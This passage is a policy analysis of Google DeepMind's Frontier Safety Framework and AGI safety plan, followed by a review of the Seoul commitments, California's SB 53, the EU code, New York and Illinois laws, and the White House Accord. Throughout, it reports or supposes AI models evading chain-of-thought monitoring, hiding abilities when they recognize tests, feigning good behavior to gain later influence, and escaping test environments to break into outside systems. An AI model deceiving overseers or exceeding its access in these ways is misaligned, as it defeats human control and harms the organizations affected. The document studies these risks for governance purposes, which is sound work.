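The company uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each critical level. Because a model could cross a level between tests, the company also sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyze the risk, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

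In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model. It now instead makes a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and assesses a later version if it is capable enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

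Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that might evade human oversight. The oversight level and two critical levels for AI research form a single category for misalignment and automated research.

| Level | What the model can do or has done | Recommended security | Safety case required |
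|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without more safeguards, it might significantly undermine human control | No set level | No |
| Research acceleration (critical) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | RAND level 3 | Yes |
| Research automation (critical) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | RAND level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Yes |

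### How version 3.1 handles misalignment

In 2024 Google DeepMind left misaligned AI to future versions of its framework. It added two levels for misaligned AI in version 2.0 (2025). A model at the lower level might undermine human control without added safeguards, and the company proposed to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A model at the upper level might undermine control even with that monitoring. The company had no safeguard for the upper level yet but was researching one.

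Seven months later, version 3.0 (2025) kept both levels but described them as "illustrative only", with no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 turned the lower level, almost word for word, into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind now has to periodically assess the risk from a model that reaches this level, including when only its own employees use it, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. This improves on version 3.0, but version 3.1 has no equivalent of the upper level, where monitoring stops working.

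That omission already matters. According to its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth level. Mowshowitz also notes that the model can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. That loss in performance is reassuring for now, because harmful research would probably be a hard task. Version 2.0 would have given the company a named threshold for when this protection failed.

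It is also odd to class a threat to human control as less than severe. Google DeepMind reasons that misalignment risks may begin at the stealth level and may become severe once a model can accelerate AI research. But a stealthy model could also be dangerous because it is very good at cyberattacks. The company treats that ability as a misuse risk and requires deployment safeguards against it only for external releases. If employees used the model internally, the danger from the model's own goals would fall under the lighter rules for tracked levels.

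The threshold for research acceleration has become less precise. In 2024 it covered a model that could significantly speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0 the example was a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, and the threshold covered models that had caused such a speedup or could cause one. Since version 3.0 the threshold has included no number and has applied only once the speedup has happened. Anthropic, by contrast, can judge its threshold met based on what it expects from future models. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds should give some advance warning, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

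Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The finding may well be right, but the report gives no number, so readers cannot know whether the company would count the near-doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic as "substantial".

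### The wording on pausing

The Future of Life Institute reads successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework as weakening the commitment to pause, from "would" to "may" to no commitment. The texts support much of this reading, but the provisions on development and on release changed in different directions.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Internal approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The company "would" pause or adopt additional protocols | No approving body named; models at critical levels need appropriate safeguards before deployment |
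| 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" a pause | For general public release of a model at a critical level |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a pause | For external release at a critical level; also for large-scale internal use at the research levels |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a pause | For external release at a critical or tracked level; also for high-risk internal use at the research and stealth levels |

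The company promised in 2024 that if a model reached an alert threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". More precise tests counted as an additional protocol, so the company could test the model more closely instead of pausing. But whichever option it chose had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, so it would have had to stop developing any model it could not secure in time.

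Version 2.0 removed that guarantee, and version 3.0 removed the sentence about a hold. Part of the rule remains in version 3.1's conditions for continuing development. A model at a critical level poses an acceptable risk for further development if it has the recommended security. The company can also judge that other security is adequate, for instance because it matches what developers of similar models use, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The company should presumably stop developing a model that meets none of these conditions, but it does not promise to, and it has enough alternatives that a halt is unlikely.

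The institute's reading of the release rules is too harsh. Google DeepMind still commits not to release a model at a critical level until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, and it has extended this requirement to some internal uses. Version 3.1 also removed the words "for example" from the conditions for accepting a risk, which makes them read more like requirements. However, the company may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the internal body approves.

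Google DeepMind has also dropped a warning, made in version 2.0, that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It may still count weak safeguards on competitors' models as a reason why releasing its own adds little risk. It lists this consideration for misuse but not for automated research, whereas OpenAI's clause on competitors covers both. However, Google DeepMind does apply its comparison with other developers' security to automated research, with the same danger of a race to the bottom.

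### The research plan

Shah and colleagues write about AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They base their approach on five assumptions:

- Developers will keep using today's general methods of machine learning for the foreseeable future.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
- Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
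- AI that automates research could set off accelerating progress.
- Abilities will grow without large sudden jumps, as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The researchers assume that AGI might come soon, so they prefer methods that a developer can add to its present training process. They also assume that AI may surpass its supervisors, so they want AI to help people supervise it. The plan depends most on the assumption that progress will be gradual, which would let researchers test their methods on weaker systems and correct mistakes before the stakes become extreme.

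Google DeepMind's plan for AGI assumes that progress will be gradual relative to computing power and research effort, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If automated researchers multiplied the effort tenfold, ten years' worth of gradual improvement might arrive in one. Researchers would still see each intermediate system but have little time to learn from it. The plan acknowledges this problem and suggests that AI may have to take over more of the safety work.

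The researchers divide the risks into four areas by the source of the harm. In misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. In a mistake, the AI causes harm it does not foresee, as when a system managing a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems. For example, companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people lose control of the economy without anyone intending it.

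The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary who can look for ways around a safeguard. The researchers think ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual deployment, can greatly reduce mistakes. They leave out structural risks because no single developer can fix them by changing its own system. This is a reasonable scope for a technical paper, but a company that relied on the paper alone would have no plan for some of the ways humans could permanently lose control.

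To counter misuse, the researchers propose identifying dangerous abilities, then restricting access, securing the weights and monitoring use. These proposals closely resemble the framework. For misalignment, the researchers propose two lines of defense.

The first is to train a model that has the intended goals. People can judge a model's behavior only if they understand it, so the plan includes "amplified oversight", in which AI helps them evaluate work they could not check alone. For example, two AI systems might debate an answer while a person judges which has found real flaws in the other's argument. Developers would also train the model on difficult and unusual cases so that its good behavior carries over to new situations.

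In the second line of defense, the developer assumes that training has failed and treats the model like an employee who might be a saboteur. It limits what the model can reach, monitors what it does and sends suspicious actions to people for review. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and other research are meant to strengthen both defenses. The two defenses are not fully independent, because if a developer uses one of its own models to monitor another, both may have learned the same faults in training.

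### Safety cases

The two documents are most similar in their use of safety cases. Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an argument that others can assess, showing how safeguards have reduced the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. A test score is not enough on its own, because the developer has to explain why it means that a particular harm is unlikely and state the assumptions behind that conclusion.

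The simplest safety case for misalignment is that the model is incapable of causing the harm. Google DeepMind's researchers made this case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They reasoned that a model secretly pursuing its own goals would need both stealth and situational awareness at a high human level to cause severe harm, and they used tests of those abilities to argue that Gemini fell short. This argument does not depend on what the model's goals are, but it fails once the model becomes capable enough, and a model that recognizes a test might hide its ability. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, with mixed evidence on how much this affects its results.

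A developer that can no longer show that its model is incapable of serious harm can argue instead that its monitoring would catch a malicious model. Version 2.0 described how to test this with "control evaluations", in which a red team tries to get harmful behavior past the monitors. Google DeepMind's researchers consider monitoring the chain of thought one of their most effective techniques. They avoid training models directly against the monitors, because a model might learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. The argument from monitoring also weakens as models improve, particularly if they can do difficult work without writing down their reasoning.

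After that, the developer would have to argue that the model has no harmful goals. An AGI developer would eventually need this argument, which is the hardest to make because a capable deceptive model would also behave well in tests. Shah and colleagues only briefly outline how their methods might combine into a safety case for AGI. Version 3.1 requires safety cases at critical levels but does not specify which kind of argument would be enough at each one. It also does not require the company to publish its safety cases or have outsiders judge them.

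### A misaligned research system

Suppose Google DeepMind trained a model that was excellent at AI research and had a goal its developers did not intend. Suppose the model also behaved well in tests because it expected to have more influence later.

Google DeepMind's framework would do little during training, because it requires safeguards against misalignment before external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development. An incident like the one in which OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing would probably fall outside these rules. In practice, Google DeepMind goes further than its framework. According to Mowshowitz's account of the Argon report, the company scans and hardens its training environments, monitors what its models do, and has a team that responds to alerts.

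The rules would become stricter once the model was ready to help with research. Google DeepMind lists automating AI research as an example of high-risk internal use, so if the model had reached the stealth level, an internal body would have to accept the remaining risk before it could be used this way. The company suggests limiting what the model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to be aligned. A footnote to this list refers to the sixth section of the AGI paper, which covers misalignment. The framework needs this research plan because "alignment training" and "monitoring" are of little use until somebody works out how to do them for a model that knows more than its supervisors.

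The footnote is the only link between the two documents on the subject of misalignment, and it creates no obligation. Google DeepMind has not promised that amplified oversight or any other method will reach a given standard before its models reach the research thresholds. Version 3.1 lets the company wait until a model reaches a level before choosing safeguards, because it cannot always predict which will be appropriate. That flexibility is useful if the research is ready in time. If the research is not ready, the company should refuse to approve the high-risk use, but the people deciding would be under pressure to accept whatever methods existed.

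Timing is also a problem, because Google DeepMind promises its full capability assessment before a model's first external release, and employees may use the model long before that. The company could adopt a deadline like Anthropic's 30-day rule for significantly riskier internal models, and state which kind of safety case it would accept for each research threshold. It would then have to show that its research had succeeded before giving a model the chance to sabotage that research.

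### Who can stop a release

Under version 3.1, an "appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind does not identify, decides whether the risk is acceptable and can therefore block a release. Version 2.0 gave three examples of bodies that might approve response plans: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 removed these names. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph governance section about internal legal, compliance and safety reviews. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk called the section thin and noted that the company still relied on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The framework does not specify whether Google's chief executive or the board of its parent company, Alphabet, could overrule a decision to block a release.

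No one outside Google has to approve a release. If a model at a critical level poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments. On September 30, 2026, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. Only trusted cybersecurity partners received it at first, because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access before release, and wrote in a blog post that it wanted to make the model widely available "as soon as possible". The episode shows that Google will stage a release when a model approaches a critical level, but not whether the internal body would refuse one indefinitely.

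The research plan does not bind the company. It sets no deadlines and gives nobody the power to stop a project if the research fails. Google DeepMind could drop a line of safety research without changing its framework.

### Risks outside both documents

Google DeepMind recognizes in version 3.1 that automated research could increase structural risks, but its safeguards consist of securing the weights and controlling how people and models use them. In version 2.0, the company acknowledged that these safeguards might not be enough. It said that faster AI development might require further measures so that safety work and social institutions could keep adapting, and that it was researching such measures. Neither later version mentions this research.

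Both documents also leave open who would control AGI if the safety work succeeded. The framework treats existing background checks and access restrictions as adequate protection against misuse by insiders. Those measures may stop a rogue employee, but they would offer little protection if the company's leaders used AGI to seize power.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has supported a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026 he also proposed a US-led standards body. Developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he thought society as a whole, not only technologists, would have to deliberate about new economic models and human purpose in a "post-scarcity world". Google DeepMind could still commit in advance to limits on its own use of AGI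 while society deliberates, but neither its framework nor its research plan includes such limits.

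## Joint pledges and laws built on company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all loosened parts of their safety frameworks without needing outside permission. A joint pledge or a law could make such changes harder by making a company answerable to other companies, a government or a court. Since 2024, leading developers have made two joint pledges on frontier AI, one at a summit in Seoul and one at the White House. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws. Most of these pledges and laws build on the framework a company writes for itself, so they can hold the company to its plan but don't ensure that the plan is adequate.

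### The Seoul promise

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies from several regions signed, and no single country could regulate them all. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the other seven: Cohere, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu in China.

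In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do so.

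The pledge companies made at the AI Seoul Summit lets each company choose its own risk thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop developing or deploying a model. This is narrower than the pledge described in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, which was not to develop or deploy models whose risks companies cannot mitigate. The pledge does not require companies to plan for existential risk, or even to cover extinction or loss of control in their frameworks.

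Even so, the Seoul pledge goes further in one respect than the frameworks companies have today, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's clause on competitors both make such exceptions, which are hard to reconcile with the pledge the two companies signed. Anthropic could reply that its current thresholds mark where it must analyze a risk more closely, not where the risk becomes intolerable. But then its policy would lack the threshold for intolerable risk that the company promised in Seoul to define.

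Only six of the twelve company frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey contained the whole promise, with conditions for halting both development and deployment. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. Within five months of the survey, Anthropic and Meta had changed their frameworks.

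### Meta, xAI and companies without a framework

Meta's first framework, from 2025, came close to the Seoul wording: the company would stop development if a model reached the "critical" threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. But the threshold was narrow, because it depended on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, such as a well-funded group developing a new biological agent much faster than it otherwise could. Once a competitor had released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled the scenario. Meta's definition of the threshold therefore left room for an exception for competitors, which OpenAI stated in a separate clause.

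In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta called the new version significantly updated and more rigorous, and parts of it are. It adds loss of control to the earlier risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also began publishing Safety & Preparedness Reports, starting with one on its model Muse Spark. But the new framework changed the instruction for a model at the highest level of risk from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations".

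This does not necessarily break the Seoul promise, which allows a company to continue if its safeguards bring the risk below its threshold. But Meta no longer states clearly what it will do if they don't. This omission matters more now that the framework covers loss of control. A company can keep criminals from misusing a finished model by not releasing it, but the danger from losing control of a model can begin during development. Stopping development may then be the only safeguard that does not depend on how well the company understands the model.

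METR noted that Magic, a startup that makes coding models, and Elon Musk's company xAI gave unusual weight to benchmark scores. Outsiders can see whether a company has exceeded a numerical limit if the company publishes its results, but the score also has to track the danger. In August 2025 xAI's limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model could lie in four cases out of ten and still pass. Honesty in a test is also only one of many things that would keep a powerful system under human control.

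xAI revised its framework as new laws took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 31, one day before California's law came into force, and it states that it complies with that law. It covers malicious use and loss of control, including but not limited to the catastrophic risks that California defines. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), from June, also draws on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. The timing suggests that the laws influenced these revisions more than the Seoul promise did.

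Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed the Seoul commitments but still had no public framework more than a year after the deadline. The commitments provide no penalty for this and no procedure for complaints. Alibaba and DeepSeek also had no framework, but they never signed. A company without a published framework may still do safety testing, but it avoids the criticism that Anthropic and Meta can face when critics compare versions of their frameworks and find that a promise has disappeared.

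### Measuring whether companies keep their word

Some of the best evidence on compliance concerns an older pledge, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023 on subjects such as outside testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average company earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

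These scores measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. A company can protect its model weights well and say little about how, since a detailed description might help a thief. Another can publish an impressive account of controls that do not work. The eleven companies' low marks for security therefore mean that outsiders could not tell whether their models were protected, without proving that they were unprotected. This is a serious weakness in a pledge that each company is supposed to keep partly because the others are keeping it.

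The earlier study that gave the median safety framework a score of 18 percent measured the quality of the frameworks as written, not whether companies followed them. Neither study could establish whether a company would stop when stopping was expensive, because that would take an observer inside the company when it made the decision. A law can at least give companies a reason to fear being caught if they don't stop.

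### What California's law adds

California made frameworks compulsory on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can count as "large". A very capable model falls outside the law if its developer trained it efficiently enough to stay below the computing limit.

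A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and assesses models against them
- how it chooses safeguards and checks whether they are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased weights
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

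California's law requires developers to describe each approach but sets few standards for it. It does not prescribe a threshold, a minimum safeguard or a condition for stopping. Developers have to describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not set how often they must use them or require them to act on the findings.

The law's larger change is to require a developer to comply with its own framework. The developer may still revise the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

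In December 2025 Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models improved or competition grew. The law still allows a company to weaken its framework, but requires it to do so publicly. Two months after welcoming the law, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause and published its reasons.

#### Internal use and incidents

SB 53 is strongest on models that developers have not released to the public. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement covers the period in which a misaligned model could sabotage research or help train its successor. But the agency receives only summaries, which it must keep confidential and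 which the law exempts from public records requests.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
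- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These definitions leave out some of the most useful warnings. When the risk is extinction, regulators can learn only from near misses. If a foreign government stole the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face without any reported injuries, so that near miss would probably have counted only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes.

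The law prohibits retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trained a dangerous model but had no safety duties might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

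#### Penalties and the incentive to be vague

Covered employees can sue over violations of the whistleblower protections, but only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. The fine alone would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions from a model, although a lawsuit could also expose internal evidence and damage the company's reputation.

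The duty to follow one's own framework can also discourage companies from making precise promises. A prosecutor can check whether a company halted training when a test score reached a stated level, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to consider appropriate measures in light of all the evidence. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was partly about this problem, because OpenAI and the watchdog that accused it read the Preparedness Framework differently. Lawmakers could counter the incentive by requiring every framework to name the findings that would stop development, which SB 53 doesn't do.

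The legislature acknowledged this limit, writing that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Its findings mention loss of control as a possible source of catastrophe, but the law only requires developers to publish a method for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, not to plan for existential risk.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

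The European Union specifies more of what a framework must contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code that year. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds both.

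Signatories have to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta's first framework left out loss of control, which signatories cannot do. The list may already have influenced what companies cover. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, has thresholds for loss of control. Two months earlier, METR had not listed loss of control among Microsoft's threat models.

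For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Anthropic once promised something similar, to define the next safety level before its models reached it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, and GPT-6 Astra is already Critical in cybersecurity. That document alone would therefore no longer satisfy the rule, and OpenAI would need a higher tier in the framework it uses for legal compliance.

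Under the code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a legal rule for when to stop. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must show them to the AI Office, the EU's supervisory body, which can challenge them. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

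The European rules also require companies to report some warning signs that SB 53 does not cover. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, including when a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. But the public learns less than under SB 53, because companies give their frameworks to the AI Office and must publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have given European officials a framework that the public has not seen.

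The code requires a company to analyze loss of control and reach a decision about it, which goes further than requiring the company to follow whatever it chose to write. It does not require a plan for keeping control of systems far more capable than people, or for deciding who would govern them. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a system that a company used only for its own research in California could fall outside it, even though automated AI research would begin with such internal systems.

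New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have applied to the danger a model posed, not only to whether its developer followed its own framework. Hochul and the legislature then agreed to replace most of the text with provisions modeled on California's. The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. New York developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. Illinois also followed California's approach in SB 315. Like California's law, the New York and Illinois laws require developers to have a framework but do not require them to plan for extinction.

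### Anthropic's two frameworks

The law makes companies follow their frameworks, so it matters which document a company chooses as its legal one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. It covers different risks from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary policy reflecting its view of best practice, even where that differs from the law.

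| Risk | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold; Anthropic assesses them separately | Yes |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Yes, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Yes |
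| Automated research | Yes | Not among the risks Anthropic lists |

By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the compliance framework's original list of risks, which brought the list into line with the four risks in the European code.

Cyberattacks are a good reason to have a legally enforceable framework as well as a voluntary policy. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for them, though Claude models have broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, and the attorney general can sue if the company does not follow it.

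Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is stronger on automated research than its compliance framework. The policy contains the threshold that Anthropic reached in November 2026, the security projects that go with it and the conditions for delaying development. These promises bear most directly on runaway AI progress, but they would have the weakest legal support if a court treated only the compliance framework as Anthropic's "frontier AI framework" under SB 53. The company could then break them without violating its duty to comply with that framework, though the ban on misleading statements and the general duty to describe how it manages risks from internal use would still apply.

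The split is defensible because a company's lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious sentences from a voluntary policy if every sentence could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic also says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than expand it to meet every legal obligation. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

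Readers of a company's voluntary policy may assume that the law enforces a promise in it when the law may not. Each company could solve this by marking which provisions it also accepts as part of its legal framework. Anthropic could start with its commitments to publish Risk Reports and to obtain board approval, which it can keep whatever its competitors do.

### What California still has to work out

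On November 10, 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated research threshold, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026). The report describes the law as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that regulate early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check what they say.

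The researchers see the law as a critical first step and write that it should not be the last. They identify three things that California still needs to do:

- build up the organizations and methods that can assess models
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- respond to recursive self-improvement

They add that early choices will shape the system for years, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks have to be and how officials sort through incident reports.

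Their first point concerns verification, the weaker half of "trust but verify". SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services reports, but no power to test models or inspect a company's evidence on site. The attorney general could seek evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Most verification therefore depends on outside evaluators, whom companies invite on their own terms. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and was unusually thorough, but Anthropic did not have to invite it.

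The warning about recursive self-improvement is harder to address by adjusting details. A quarterly summary may be frequent enough when a model takes many months to develop, but it would be much less useful if AI compressed a year of progress into a few weeks. California could ask for immediate notice when a developer reaches its own automated research threshold. As of November, the public had learned about Anthropic's threshold from a stock market filing.

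Some contributors moved to organizations with a stake in the law after completing their work on the report. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to seek other opinions, particularly on how strict California should be, but the main criticisms are easy to check against the text of the law.

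By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The Office of Emergency Services must also start publishing anonymized reports on incidents. How much these reports contain will depend on how many events meet the law's narrow definition of an incident.

### The White House Accord

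The federal government has so far preferred a pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed at Seoul, did not sign the accord.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signing followed disclosures from three of the companies. Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models went beyond their intended limits.

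The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). First, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

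This structure resembles financial auditing and would be a significant change for some companies. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety and security, but Google DeepMind's framework does not identify which body approves risky releases, so a named committee of independent directors would make its decisions easier to follow. The Accord also covers training, when a model can escape a test environment long before release.

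However, the Accord gives auditors little to measure against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor. Auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a company's monitoring system is meant to catch 80 percent of a certain kind of dangerous behavior, an auditor could confirm that it does and issue a clean report without deciding whether missing the other 20 percent is acceptable.

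The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire its outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, and that it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027.

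The promise about the board is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing an assessment, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

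Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord creates no new legal duties. Existing law might still give it some force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. A company would be taking a risk if it advertised an audit it never commissioned, but probably not if it commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

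The Accord addresses existential risk less than any other instrument that developers have signed since 2024. It mentions alignment, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but it has no thresholds, no rule for stopping and no provision for automated research. It also does not require a public framework of the kind companies promised at Seoul. Its advantage is that it brings outsiders into the six companies within weeks and gives auditors a board committee to which they can report serious faults.

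The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them unchanged, a company would have to hire an auditor but could still choose the standard the auditor used to judge it.

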